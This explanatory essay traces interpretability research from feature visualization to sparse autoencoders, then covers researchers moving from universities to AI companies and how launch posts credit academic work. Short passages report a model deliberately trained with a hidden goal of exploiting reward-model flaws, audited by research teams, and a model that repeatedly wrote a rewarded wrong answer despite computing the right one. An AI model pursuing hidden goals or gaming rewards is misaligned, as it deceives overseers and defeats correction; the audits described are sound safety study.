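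### Pictures of what a unit responds to

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) looked for the image that most strongly activates a given unit. The Montréal group kept the network's weights fixed and changed the image, whereas ordinary training changes the weights. They started from random pixels, used backpropagation to find how each pixel affected the unit, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to activate it more strongly. To their surprise, nine different random starts mostly led to the same picture. One of their two datasets consisted of patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs, a documented link to vision science.

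AlexNet made the question more pressing because nobody understood how the best image-recognition system now worked. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), from Oxford, applied the Montréal method to a network like AlexNet and produced a picture of what the network associated with each category. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), from New York University, traced a unit's activity back through the layers to the pixels that caused it. For example, the photographs that most strongly activated one unit seemed to have little in common until this method showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

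Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve AlexNet. The pictures showed that its first layer was missing medium-sized detail, so they gave it smaller filters and got a more accurate network.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues, all at MIT, used a score to replace human judgement of what each picture showed. They collected images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, wheels and colours. For each unit, they outlined the areas where it was most active and compared these with the marked areas. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area. If a unit's outline and a lamp each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50 / 150 = 0.33. They called any unit that scored above 0.04 a detector. That is a lenient threshold, but they reported that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

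Their most important experiment tested whether single units were special. The 2013 paper on fooling a network with invisible changes to a picture had also reported that random mixtures of units were as meaningful as single ones. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures that carried the same information, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So individual units in that network did mean something, though the network could have worked equally well if they hadn't.

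### Olah's route

Olah left university to support an acquaintance from a Toronto hackerspace whom the police had wrongly suspected of making bombs. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for people under 20 to pursue their own projects. He worked on 3D printers for about a year, then switched to machine learning.

Chris Olah had no formal training in the subject, but he had mentors. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he says that Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated him like a graduate student for six months to a year. Yoshua Bengio then accepted him as a PhD student, but Olah instead took an internship that Jeff Dean offered him at Google Brain, and stayed for two years.

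In 2015 Olah's colleague Alex Mordvintsev discovered DeepDream, which alters an image to excite a whole layer of a network, filling the image with dog faces and swirling colours. It used basically the same procedure as the Montréal work. Olah applied the procedure to single categories and found that the network's picture of a barbell included an arm holding the barbell. He later told 80,000 Hours that the team had not really understood what it had discovered, and that it produced clearer pictures of individual units only after the public had lost interest.

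Olah also co-founded *Distill*, an online journal launched in 2017 that specialised in clear explanations with interactive diagrams. It gave interpretability researchers somewhere to publish work that depended on looking at hundreds of images. The editors stopped taking new papers in 2021. By then Olah had left Google to set up an interpretability team at OpenAI, then left OpenAI to help start Anthropic.

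### What the circuits work claimed

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative:

1. Networks are made of features, which are meaningful properties of the input such as curves or dog heads. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activity. (A neuron here is simply a unit.)
2. The weights between features form circuits, which people can read as small algorithms.
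3. Different networks learn similar features and circuits.

All six researchers were at OpenAI. They studied InceptionV1, an image network from Google, and their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves. Each of these neurons responds most strongly to a curve at one angle, and as the image is rotated, the neuron for the next angle responds instead. The team then wrote weights by hand, based on its explanation of how curve detection works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. This is stronger evidence than a suggestive picture, because weights based on a wrong explanation would probably have failed to detect curves in the same way.

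The evidence for the third claim was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. It came from a few simple features that appeared in several image networks. They acknowledged that others had already made versions of the first and third claims. Several of their tests were standard in visual neuroscience. They thanked Olshausen for his comments, and Olah had presented the ideas at the Redwood Center, Olshausen's institute at Berkeley.

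Some neurons did not fit the scheme. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Another neuron clearly detected cars, but the next layer spread the car information over neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team named this superposition.

### Three features in two neurons

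In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network needs to store three features in two neurons, whose values can be negative. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, it adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two neuron values by the matching numbers in the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

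| Active features | Neuron values | Readings before removing negatives | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, it identifies the right ones but at half strength, and when three are active, it recovers nothing. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once in 0.7% of cases. If each is active 50% of the time, this happens in half of cases.

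The first neuron changes whenever any of the three features is active, so researchers can't tell which feature is active by looking at that neuron alone.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Nearly all of them worked at Anthropic, and the other affiliation was Harvard. They trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. The network stored all five when the features were rarely active, but kept only the two most important when they were often active. Elhage and colleagues noted that the idea was closely related to compressed sensing in mathematics and to older theories of how groups of nerve cells represent information. They contributed a case where the right answer was known, which let them show that superposition had happened. They were much less sure how far the result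 applied to real models.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores features in superposition, a researcher has to recover them from the mixed-up neuron values. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network for this purpose. It takes the layer's neuron values, x, and converts them into a longer list of feature strengths, f, none of them negative. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's learned direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

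loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f_i.

The autoencoder's cost has two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty on active features. This is essentially Olshausen and Field's cost with the absolute-value penalty. Their program had to search for the right amount of each feature for every new image, whereas an autoencoder calculates the amounts in one step, which makes it practical to run on billions of words.

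In the two-neuron example, suppose the neuron values are (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce these values exactly. So do strengths of 2, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first, simpler explanation.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate how strong features are. Reducing the first feature's strength from 1 to 0.95, for example, adds 0.0025 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.005. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind reduced this bias with designs that limit how many features are active rather than how strong they are.

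### Two papers in three weeks

Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, published early results with sparse autoencoders in December 2022, three months after the toy models paper. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and three others applied the method to open Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Most of the group worked with independent organisations such as EleutherAI, and Sharkey was by then at Apollo Research. To score a feature, they had one language model describe it and another use the description to predict when it would be active. The autoencoder's features scored better than single neurons or features from older statistical methods.

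Anthropic published its own paper about three weeks later, with Trenton Bricken as first author. In the main experiment, his team extracted 4,096 features from a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A member of the team scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. When the team replaced the neuron values with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, so the features did not capture everything the layer does.

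The paper is also a chapter of Bricken's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). One feature in the paper responded to Arabic script, and others to Hebrew and to DNA sequences. When the team held the Arabic feature at a high value, the model wrote Arabic. A second model, trained separately, had a very similar feature.

Other results were harder to interpret. An autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but the version with 4,096 features had three. If features keep splitting as the autoencoder grows, it is unclear which set, if any, the model really uses.

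Both papers cited Olshausen and Field. They also cited a 2021 paper in which Olshausen, Yann LeCun and two younger researchers had used sparse coding to find features inside a transformer. Princeton researchers had used it earlier to separate the meanings of a word, such as "tie" as clothing and "tie" as a drawn match. The basic idea of applying sparse coding to language models therefore came from academic research. The 2023 teams added a method that needed less computation, a reason to expect it to work, and much more systematic tests.

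Anthropic employed Bricken when he did this work, so the company gets the credit for the paper. But he was also a doctoral student under the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman, and he came to the problem from the same tradition as Olshausen. The rest of his thesis is about sparse activity in brains and artificial networks.

### Is the method useful?

The companies scaled the method up quickly. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and OpenAI extracted 16 million from GPT-4. The larger question was whether the features helped anyone do something they could not already do.

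Several results from early 2025 were discouraging. Stanford researchers found that asking for a topic in the prompt steered models towards it better than turning up a feature. At MIT, a team tested whether features made it easier to detect particular kinds of text, and across 113 datasets found no consistent advantage over simple classifiers trained directly on the neuron values. EleutherAI researchers trained two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large example only about 30% of the features matched. In March, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple classifier was also better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, and that it had made them a lower priority.

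Defenders can reply that researchers in these tests were mostly looking for something they already knew how to describe. A simple classifier needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an autoencoder can find a feature nobody thought to look for. In an Anthropic experiment that March, four teams investigated a model that the company had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its reward models. Three teams found the hidden goal, and some of them used sparse autoencoders. All three also had the training data, which helped a great deal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the features. The same month, Anthropic used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes and does arithmetic, but said it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

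Sparse autoencoders were still in use in 2026. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 described a mathematics problem for which training had rewarded the wrong answer. The model repeatedly worked out the right answer and then wrote the wrong one. Researchers found that features they interpreted as representing panic and anxiety were active while this happened. They might not have known to look for this otherwise, but the active features do not establish that the model felt anything.

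On current evidence, the method is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about a model, but a poor choice for finding a known problem if a simple classifier can detect it.

### How much of the work is in universities?

Interpretability has no agreed boundary, so any exact percentage would be arbitrary, but the division of labour is clearer. Companies train the largest autoencoders, and only they can look inside closed models such as Claude. University researchers do much of the testing on smaller, open models. Of the four critical studies from early 2025, university researchers led two, and an independent institute and a company led one each.

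Academics often use tools that companies have paid for. In 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. It released a second collection in December 2025, after its team had made the method a lower priority. Public money pays for some tools too. David Bau, who led the network dissection work as an MIT student, is now a professor at Northeastern University. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave his project $9 million for a shared service that lets researchers run experiments inside large open models their universities could not afford to host.

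## How many researchers move from universities to AI companies, and what changes when they do?

By 2019 about two-thirds of AI researchers in the United States worked outside universities, and by 2022 seven in ten new AI PhDs went into industry. Researchers who move to companies earn much more, publish much less and obtain more patents. The professors who joined frontier labs in 2026 attracted the most attention, but younger researchers have always been far more likely to leave.

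### Counting who left

Akcigit and colleagues have the best data on where AI researchers work. They matched people who had published scientific papers to US Census Bureau job records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Earlier studies often tracked researchers through their publications and lost track of anyone who stopped publishing, but job records still cover those people.

In 2001, 48% of these AI researchers worked in industry, and by 2019, 68% did. An AI researcher here is anyone who has published more in AI, or in a neighbouring subject such as mathematical optimisation, than in any other field. Industry means every employer except universities, colleges and training schools. This includes hospitals, and researchers over 45 who left universities often went into health care. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show how many people work at frontier labs.

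By the early 2020s, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year, up from 2.2% about a decade before. Among those under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. If 6.6% of a group left each year and none returned, about half would be gone after ten years. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

After 2017, the yearly rate at which younger researchers left universities for big, established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this rise with the transformer, which favored companies that already had data and computers. Their category of big, established companies includes only firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Going by founding dates, Google reached that age only in 2018, which may explain part of the rise, and Meta, OpenAI and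 Anthropic were too young to count.

### What new PhDs do

The usual source on new graduates is the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American computing departments where their PhDs went. Stanford's AI Index has used it to track AI specialists. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites the index as showing that 40.9% of the class of 2011 went into industry and 41.6% into academia. For the class of 2022, the figures were 70.7% and 20%.

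Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) report a much lower figure in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They matched about 150,000 authors of computer science papers to online career profiles and found that 53% of the PhDs who graduated in 2020 were working in industry three years later. The figures differ mainly because they cover different groups of people.

| Source | Who is in the count | When | Share in industry |
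|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | New AI PhDs from North American departments | 2022 | 70.7% |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | PhDs worldwide who published in any area of computer science | Three years after graduating in 2020 | 53% |
| Akcigit and colleagues | AI researchers of all ages in the United States | 2019 | 68% |

The 53% includes graduates in subjects such as databases and the theory of computation, who are more likely to stay in universities. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each AI paper a student published before finishing the PhD was associated with a 0.7-point higher chance of starting at one of six large technology companies, while papers in other areas were associated with a higher chance of an academic job. The best figure for AI specialists in North America is therefore about 70%. It dates from the year ChatGPT was released, so it cannot show how the boom that followed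 affected graduates' choices.

The shift towards companies has been larger for the most sought-after jobs. Three years after graduating, 26% of PhDs from the class of 2005 were on the tenure track (the route to a permanent professorship), and 5% worked at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. For the class of 2020, the shares were 15% and 11%. The 11% excludes everyone who joined OpenAI or Anthropic. Graduates of the 50 highest-ranked departments moved towards the six companies slightly faster than other graduates, so the companies were not simply hiring people whom universities did not want.

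### Does a published paper lead to a company job?

Researchers who publish in AI are more likely to join a large technology company. This may be because the companies look for published authors, or because people who already want to work there choose AI. The ideal test would be to accept some papers at random and then follow their authors' careers. Miserocchi and colleagues approximated this using records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's three main conferences, which makes all submissions, referees' scores and decisions public.

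ICLR reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, and a 6 means that a paper barely merits acceptance. The conference accepted more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the decision depended heavily on which editor handled them. In 2014, NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two sets of reviewers judge some of the same papers. The second set rejected 60% of those that the first had accepted.

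Miserocchi and colleagues took about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and, for their main comparison, left out anyone already at one of the six companies. A plain comparison of accepted and rejected authors would mislead, because the accepted ones had better scores and, on average, stronger careers already. So the team estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the referees' scores and the author's age, education, publications and past jobs. It then gave each rejected author a weight of

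p / (1 − p).

A rejected author whose paper had an 80% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, while one whose paper had a 20% chance gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Rejected authors whose papers had a good chance therefore count most in the comparison group. The team tuned the weights until the two groups matched on average, then compared how each group's employment changed after the decision, which removes any constant difference between them.

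Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. That is a large effect for one paper, given that only about 11% of recent PhDs worked at these companies. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, whose chance of joining a company that sponsored the conference rose by 10 percentage points within three years.

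The causal claim holds only if the weights capture everything that matters. An editor and an employer may both have noticed a weakness that the scores did not reflect. On the other hand, authors usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere and often get it published within a year, which would make the measured effect too small. The evidence is good, but weaker than a real lottery would provide.

Acceptance made female students more likely to get a tenure-track job but no more likely to join one of the six companies, while it made male students more likely to join one of the companies but no more likely to get a tenure-track job. This fits the census data, in which women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in academia over two decades but only from 19% to 23% in industry. Neither study establishes why men and women differ.

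The ICLR result also shows that technology companies rely on academia for more than techniques. Volunteer referees, many of them academics, judge which young researchers have done good work, and the companies use those judgments to decide whom to hire.

### The pay gap

In 2001, AI researchers at the 99th percentile of pay in their sector earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The gap grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the gap for scientists in general grew by 75%. Akcigit and colleagues probably understate the gap in AI, because their records leave out unexercised stock options.

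Few researchers earn anything like this. In the 2010s, men doing AI research averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia. The academic average was slightly lower than in the decade before, and it includes PhD students, whose growing numbers pull it down. It is fairer to compare people who changed jobs. AI scientists who left for industry ended up earning 63% more than similar ones who moved between universities, while the difference for scientists in all fields was 23%.

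Offers have since far exceeded the range in these data. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, a March 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. That researcher had co-founded a start-up, so the offer is a poor guide to what a professor could expect.

Some academics raise their income without leaving their universities. The share of university AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true share is higher because the records do not include consulting.

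### Fewer papers, more patents

Changing jobs can interrupt research, even when the move is between universities. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared scientists who left for industry with scientists who changed universities, matched by age, field and year. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved. Three years after the move, those in industry published 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, and obtained 530% more patents.

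Few AI academics had patents to begin with, so the patent figure makes the change look larger than it was. After researchers moved to companies, their chance of obtaining at least one patent in a given year rose by 6 percentage points, while their chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30 points, or about a third.

Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar result from different records. They compared researchers who joined one of the six companies with those who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those who joined a company published 57% fewer papers overall, 46% fewer in AI and 65% fewer in the rest of computer science. They estimated that, across everyone who chose a company, the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year.

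They call this a rough calculation. Researchers who hope for a company job may publish as much as they can beforehand, in which case some of the decline would have happened anyway and the estimate is too high. If their output would have kept growing at a university, the estimate is too low. It also covers only public work, and a company researcher who stops publishing may be doing equally good work that only colleagues see.

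The missing papers were not necessarily the important ones, because people who joined the six companies went on to write more AI papers in the top tenth by citations, although they wrote fewer such papers in other areas. The companies' gain in highly cited AI work seems to have come partly at the expense of the rest of computer science. But Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that the work of people who moved tended to become less novel and less influential.

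All the moves in Akcigit and colleagues' before-and-after comparison took place by 2018, when Google and OpenAI still published most of their important methods. Frontier companies have since cut back on publishing. The Information reported in June 2026 that, partly in response, Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski was urging academics to publish openly instead of joining big technology companies. A researcher who joins a frontier lab today probably publishes even less than the researchers in that comparison did.

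### The professors who moved in 2026

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto received the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, presents his move as the latest in a series of moves that had spread from computer science to economics, philosophy and public policy. Three economists joined Google and Anthropic that summer: Alex Imas of Chicago, Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia. Like Tsimerman, all three are on leave from their universities.

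Headlines about professors "leaving" often blur the difference between leave and resignation.

| Professor | University | Went to | Position at the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman, mathematics | Toronto | OpenAI | On leave |
| Jelani Nelson, computer science | Berkeley | Anthropic | On leave |
| Rahul Jain, engineering | Southern California | Google DeepMind | On leave |
| Ben Levinstein, philosophy | Illinois | Anthropic | On leave, then resigned |
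| Tino Cuéllar, law | Stanford | Anthropic | Gave up one post, on leave from another |
| Christopher Stubbs, physics | Harvard | Anthropic's oversight trust | Still on the faculty |

Temporary leave from a university can become a permanent move. Levinstein had been at Anthropic on leave from a tenured post, and in March 2026 Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that he would leave Illinois permanently in the autumn. Social Science Space (2026) reported that Cuéllar was giving up the directorship of a Stanford research centre, after a very short time in the post, to run Anthropic's policy work.

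Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not its staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The trust can appoint a majority of the company's board. He had previously helped Harvard's arts and sciences faculty get access to AI models, including Claude. He therefore doesn't count among the departures, though his case raises its own questions about independence.

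Other cases are unclear. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois both joined Meta in July, and 张 could not say whether Koyejo would keep teaching.

Nobody has a complete count of the moves. A rough tally by The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. That total includes people who moved years ago, so it does not show how many moved in 2026. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that departures had risen sharply in 2026, but this is his impression from inside one department.

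Whether the professors on leave return will matter more than how many left. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. The census figures support him, since about 70% of earlier leavers were still in industry after five years, but they do not separate leave from resignation. Departments find it hard to replace someone who might come back, so a long leave can harm students more than a prompt resignation would.

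Universities are hiring too. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, describe at least five faculty searches during a hiring freeze, mostly for people who would apply AI to other sciences. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, found strong demand for philosophers of AI in an otherwise bleak job market. These posts expand academic work on AI, but few replace somebody who could build a large model or study its internal workings.

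### Routes that skip the PhD

Companies and independent bodies have also created their own routes into research. In 2016, Google Brain began a one-year residency with 27 places for people who wanted to learn deep learning research and did not necessarily have a doctorate in the field. OpenAI later ran a paid six-month residency for people from other fields.

The best-known programme in AI safety is MATS, which began in 2021 with ties to a Stanford research initiative and now runs independently. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, many of them company employees, for a few months of supervised work. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 46% answered. Of those who answered, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and another 29% did alignment research independently. People who had left the field were probably less likely to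 reply, so the shares among all participants may be lower.

Anthropic started a fellowship at the end of 2024, with 10 to 15 places in the first group and about twice as many in the next. Fellows get a mentor, a weekly stipend and a computing budget. Anthropic says more than 80% of the first group produced a paper and over 40% later joined the company full-time.

These numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 4,000 people who earn a PhD in computer science or electrical engineering in the United States every year, but they are significant in AI safety because the field is small. The programmes work much like a PhD compressed into a few months, with a mentor instead of a supervisor. Unlike a PhD student, though, a beginner doesn't have time to pursue a question that the mentor thinks is mistaken.

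### Who does the safety research?

How much AI safety research comes from universities depends on what counts as safety. Using a broad definition, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI articles. Universities almost certainly wrote most of them, since industry's share of all AI papers was only 32% at the end of Akcigit and colleagues' data.

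Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams used a much narrower definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They looked for papers about preventing large-scale accidents or misuse and found 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. This count can't be compared with the 30,000 because the two cover different subjects and mostly different years. The companies' share of this narrower research is surely much larger, but it can't be calculated from the study because Delaney and colleagues did not count university papers.

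The two sectors also choose different topics. Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias. Delaney and colleagues likewise found few or no company papers on what happens when many AI systems interact, and doubted that companies would have much reason to write them. If so, moving more safety researchers into companies would change which dangers people study, even if the total number of researchers stayed the same.

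They predicted less accurately that companies would also neglect a third area, deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study them. Anthropic did this for its 2025 experiment on a model with a hidden goal. Company priorities can change quickly, so it is risky to leave a topic to universities on the assumption that no company will work on it.

### Teachers, open work and critics

Gonzalez describes a cycle that used to benefit both universities and companies. Professors spent time in industry, learned things they could not have learned on campus and came back to teach them. If they stop coming back, students lose the teaching and companies eventually lose well-trained students. Gofman and Jin found some evidence of this kind of harm. When AI professors left a university, its students founded fewer AI start-ups. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, has said publicly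 that she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, fears that professors who join companies with closed models will leave Western researchers less able to compete with China's open models. Before Koyejo moved to Meta, one of his doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model that remains available to everyone. The next student who wants to do similar work may have to find another supervisor.

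Independent criticism is harder to measure. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that the mere prospect of a company job can narrow what people study and recommend. He said most people on the floor of his former office at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. He has said publicly that he would never work for a big technology company, but he would accept money from an AI lab through a third party, which suggests how difficult full independence has become. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, extends the worry to government, which will need experts who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them.

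Brad Carson, a former university president, says former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He would not name the companies, so nobody can check his claim. But he chairs a political campaign group that Anthropic supports, so he has no obvious motive for inventing it.

One reason to move to a company is its greater resources. Industry now produces more than 90% of notable models, according to Stanford figures that the consultancy BCG cites. When Anca Dragan joined DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. Even Gonzalez, who regrets the departures, said that if he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to return to a university and work with poorly equipped students.

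The argument is weaker for the economists. They gain access to records of how people use chatbots, but Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI until May 2026, told Tiku that such records are less useful for predicting job losses than outsiders assume. A researcher cannot tell from a ChatGPT conversation whether the user's employer is about to replace them. That would require watching companies reorganise their work, which an economist can do just as well from a university.

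A leave of absence protects a professor's job, but the company still decides what the professor may publish during the leave. Public computing would protect academic independence more directly. An essay on Schneier on Security argues for public-interest projects such as Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities and a national computing centre built in 2025. Academics can examine every stage of how Apertus was made without asking a company's permission. However, it is much less capable than the leading models, so researchers studying how those models behave still need the companies' cooperation.

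## Do company announcements and news reports leave the academic history out?

Launch posts often leave out the academic history of a company's methods, though the accompanying technical papers usually include some of it. Studies of news coverage have found that journalists rely more on company sources than on academics. No published study seems to have measured how often launch posts or news articles explain where a technique came from.

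### Six launch posts

A comparison of six company posts can illustrate how companies give credit, but it can't show how often they do it well. Four of the posts were widely noticed and cover different kinds of work: a training method, a scientific tool, a chatbot and an interpretability method. The other two, OpenAI's mathematics announcements of August and September 2026, were chosen because mathematicians had objected to them, which biases the comparison towards poor credit. The table counts outside work only if the company named or described it in words, because many readers don't follow links.

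| Post | Outside work the company mentioned | What a fuller account adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on learning from preferences, 2017 | No names, only four links | The paper discusses 27 earlier works |
| DeepMind on AlphaFold, 2020 | Scientists who framed the problem and ran the test | The paper cites earlier prediction methods |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT, 2022 | Sources for a feedback contest | The InstructGPT paper cites the 2017 paper |
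| Anthropic on features in Claude, 2024 | "Classical machine learning" in general | The paper goes back to Olshausen and Field |
| OpenAI on ten mathematical results, 2026 | Names attached to the problems, and later papers that built on OpenAI's work | Mathematicians pointed to papers from 2016 and 2019 |
| OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, 2026 | An early pioneer and two current rivals | Reporters traced the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid |

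In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI gave earlier research half a sentence, writing that others had explored machine learning with human feedback and linking four of the words. It added that it had scaled the approach up. It did name its three collaborators at DeepMind. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues discussed 27 earlier works in the related research section alone, including those from Paris and Oregon.

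Five years later, OpenAI (2022) explained how it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF without naming anyone outside the company who had developed the method. The two technical papers in its reference list are both OpenAI's own and concern over-optimisation, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model. OpenAI took more care to acknowledge the sources of a contest that offered users up to $500 in credits for useful feedback than those of the training method. A footnote cites four sources for the contest idea, including a report from the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in software, and a 2018 essay by JB Rubinovitz.

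DeepMind gave academics more credit in November 2020, when it announced that AlphaFold could predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It named Christian Anfinsen and Cyrus Levinthal, who had framed the problem about half a century earlier, and John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis, who had founded the contest in which AlphaFold had just excelled. It also said that the system had learned from about 170,000 structures in a public archive. But it acknowledged earlier methods only with a general tribute to scientists in the field. Academics had worked out that two parts of a protein probably touch if mutations in them tend to occur together, and AlphaFold relied on this kind of evidence. The announcement didn't cite that work, but the AlphaFold paper did in July 2021.

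Anthropic's May 2024 post about the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet said that its method, dictionary learning, was borrowed from classical machine learning, but did not name anyone who had developed it. In the paper, Anthropic's researchers traced the method to Olshausen and Field.

In the posts from before 2026, the companies more readily credited people who had posed a problem, supplied a test or joined the project than people who had devised an earlier method. But OpenAI did not claim to have invented learning from human feedback, nor did Anthropic claim to have invented dictionary learning.

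### Why the history of a method drops out

Launch posts leave out the academic history partly because they are meant to tell the public what is new, and few people would read a literature review in one. OpenAI also had modest expectations for ChatGPT, which it regarded as a research preview. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven quotes Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, as saying that the company had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. A company that sees its product as a polished version of older technology has little reason to recount that technology's history.

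Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out the names of the Paris researchers. The 2017 post included an invitation to apply for a job and six lines of code for a hand-written backflip reward, both of which took up more space than the names would have.

Another cause is normal academic citation practice. At each stage between the Paris and Oregon work and ChatGPT, researchers cited only what they had directly built on. A reader who starts from ChatGPT therefore has to follow three references to reach a university laboratory, even if nobody hid anything.

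University researchers also favour recent work. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Janvijay Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. Around 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of a cited work rose until 2014 and has fallen since. Of the 27 works in Christiano and colleagues' section on related research, 21 likewise dated from 2012 or later, although they cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula elsewhere. This habit can explain how a technique from the 1990s gets lost, but not why OpenAI's post did not name a group whose paper was only five years old.

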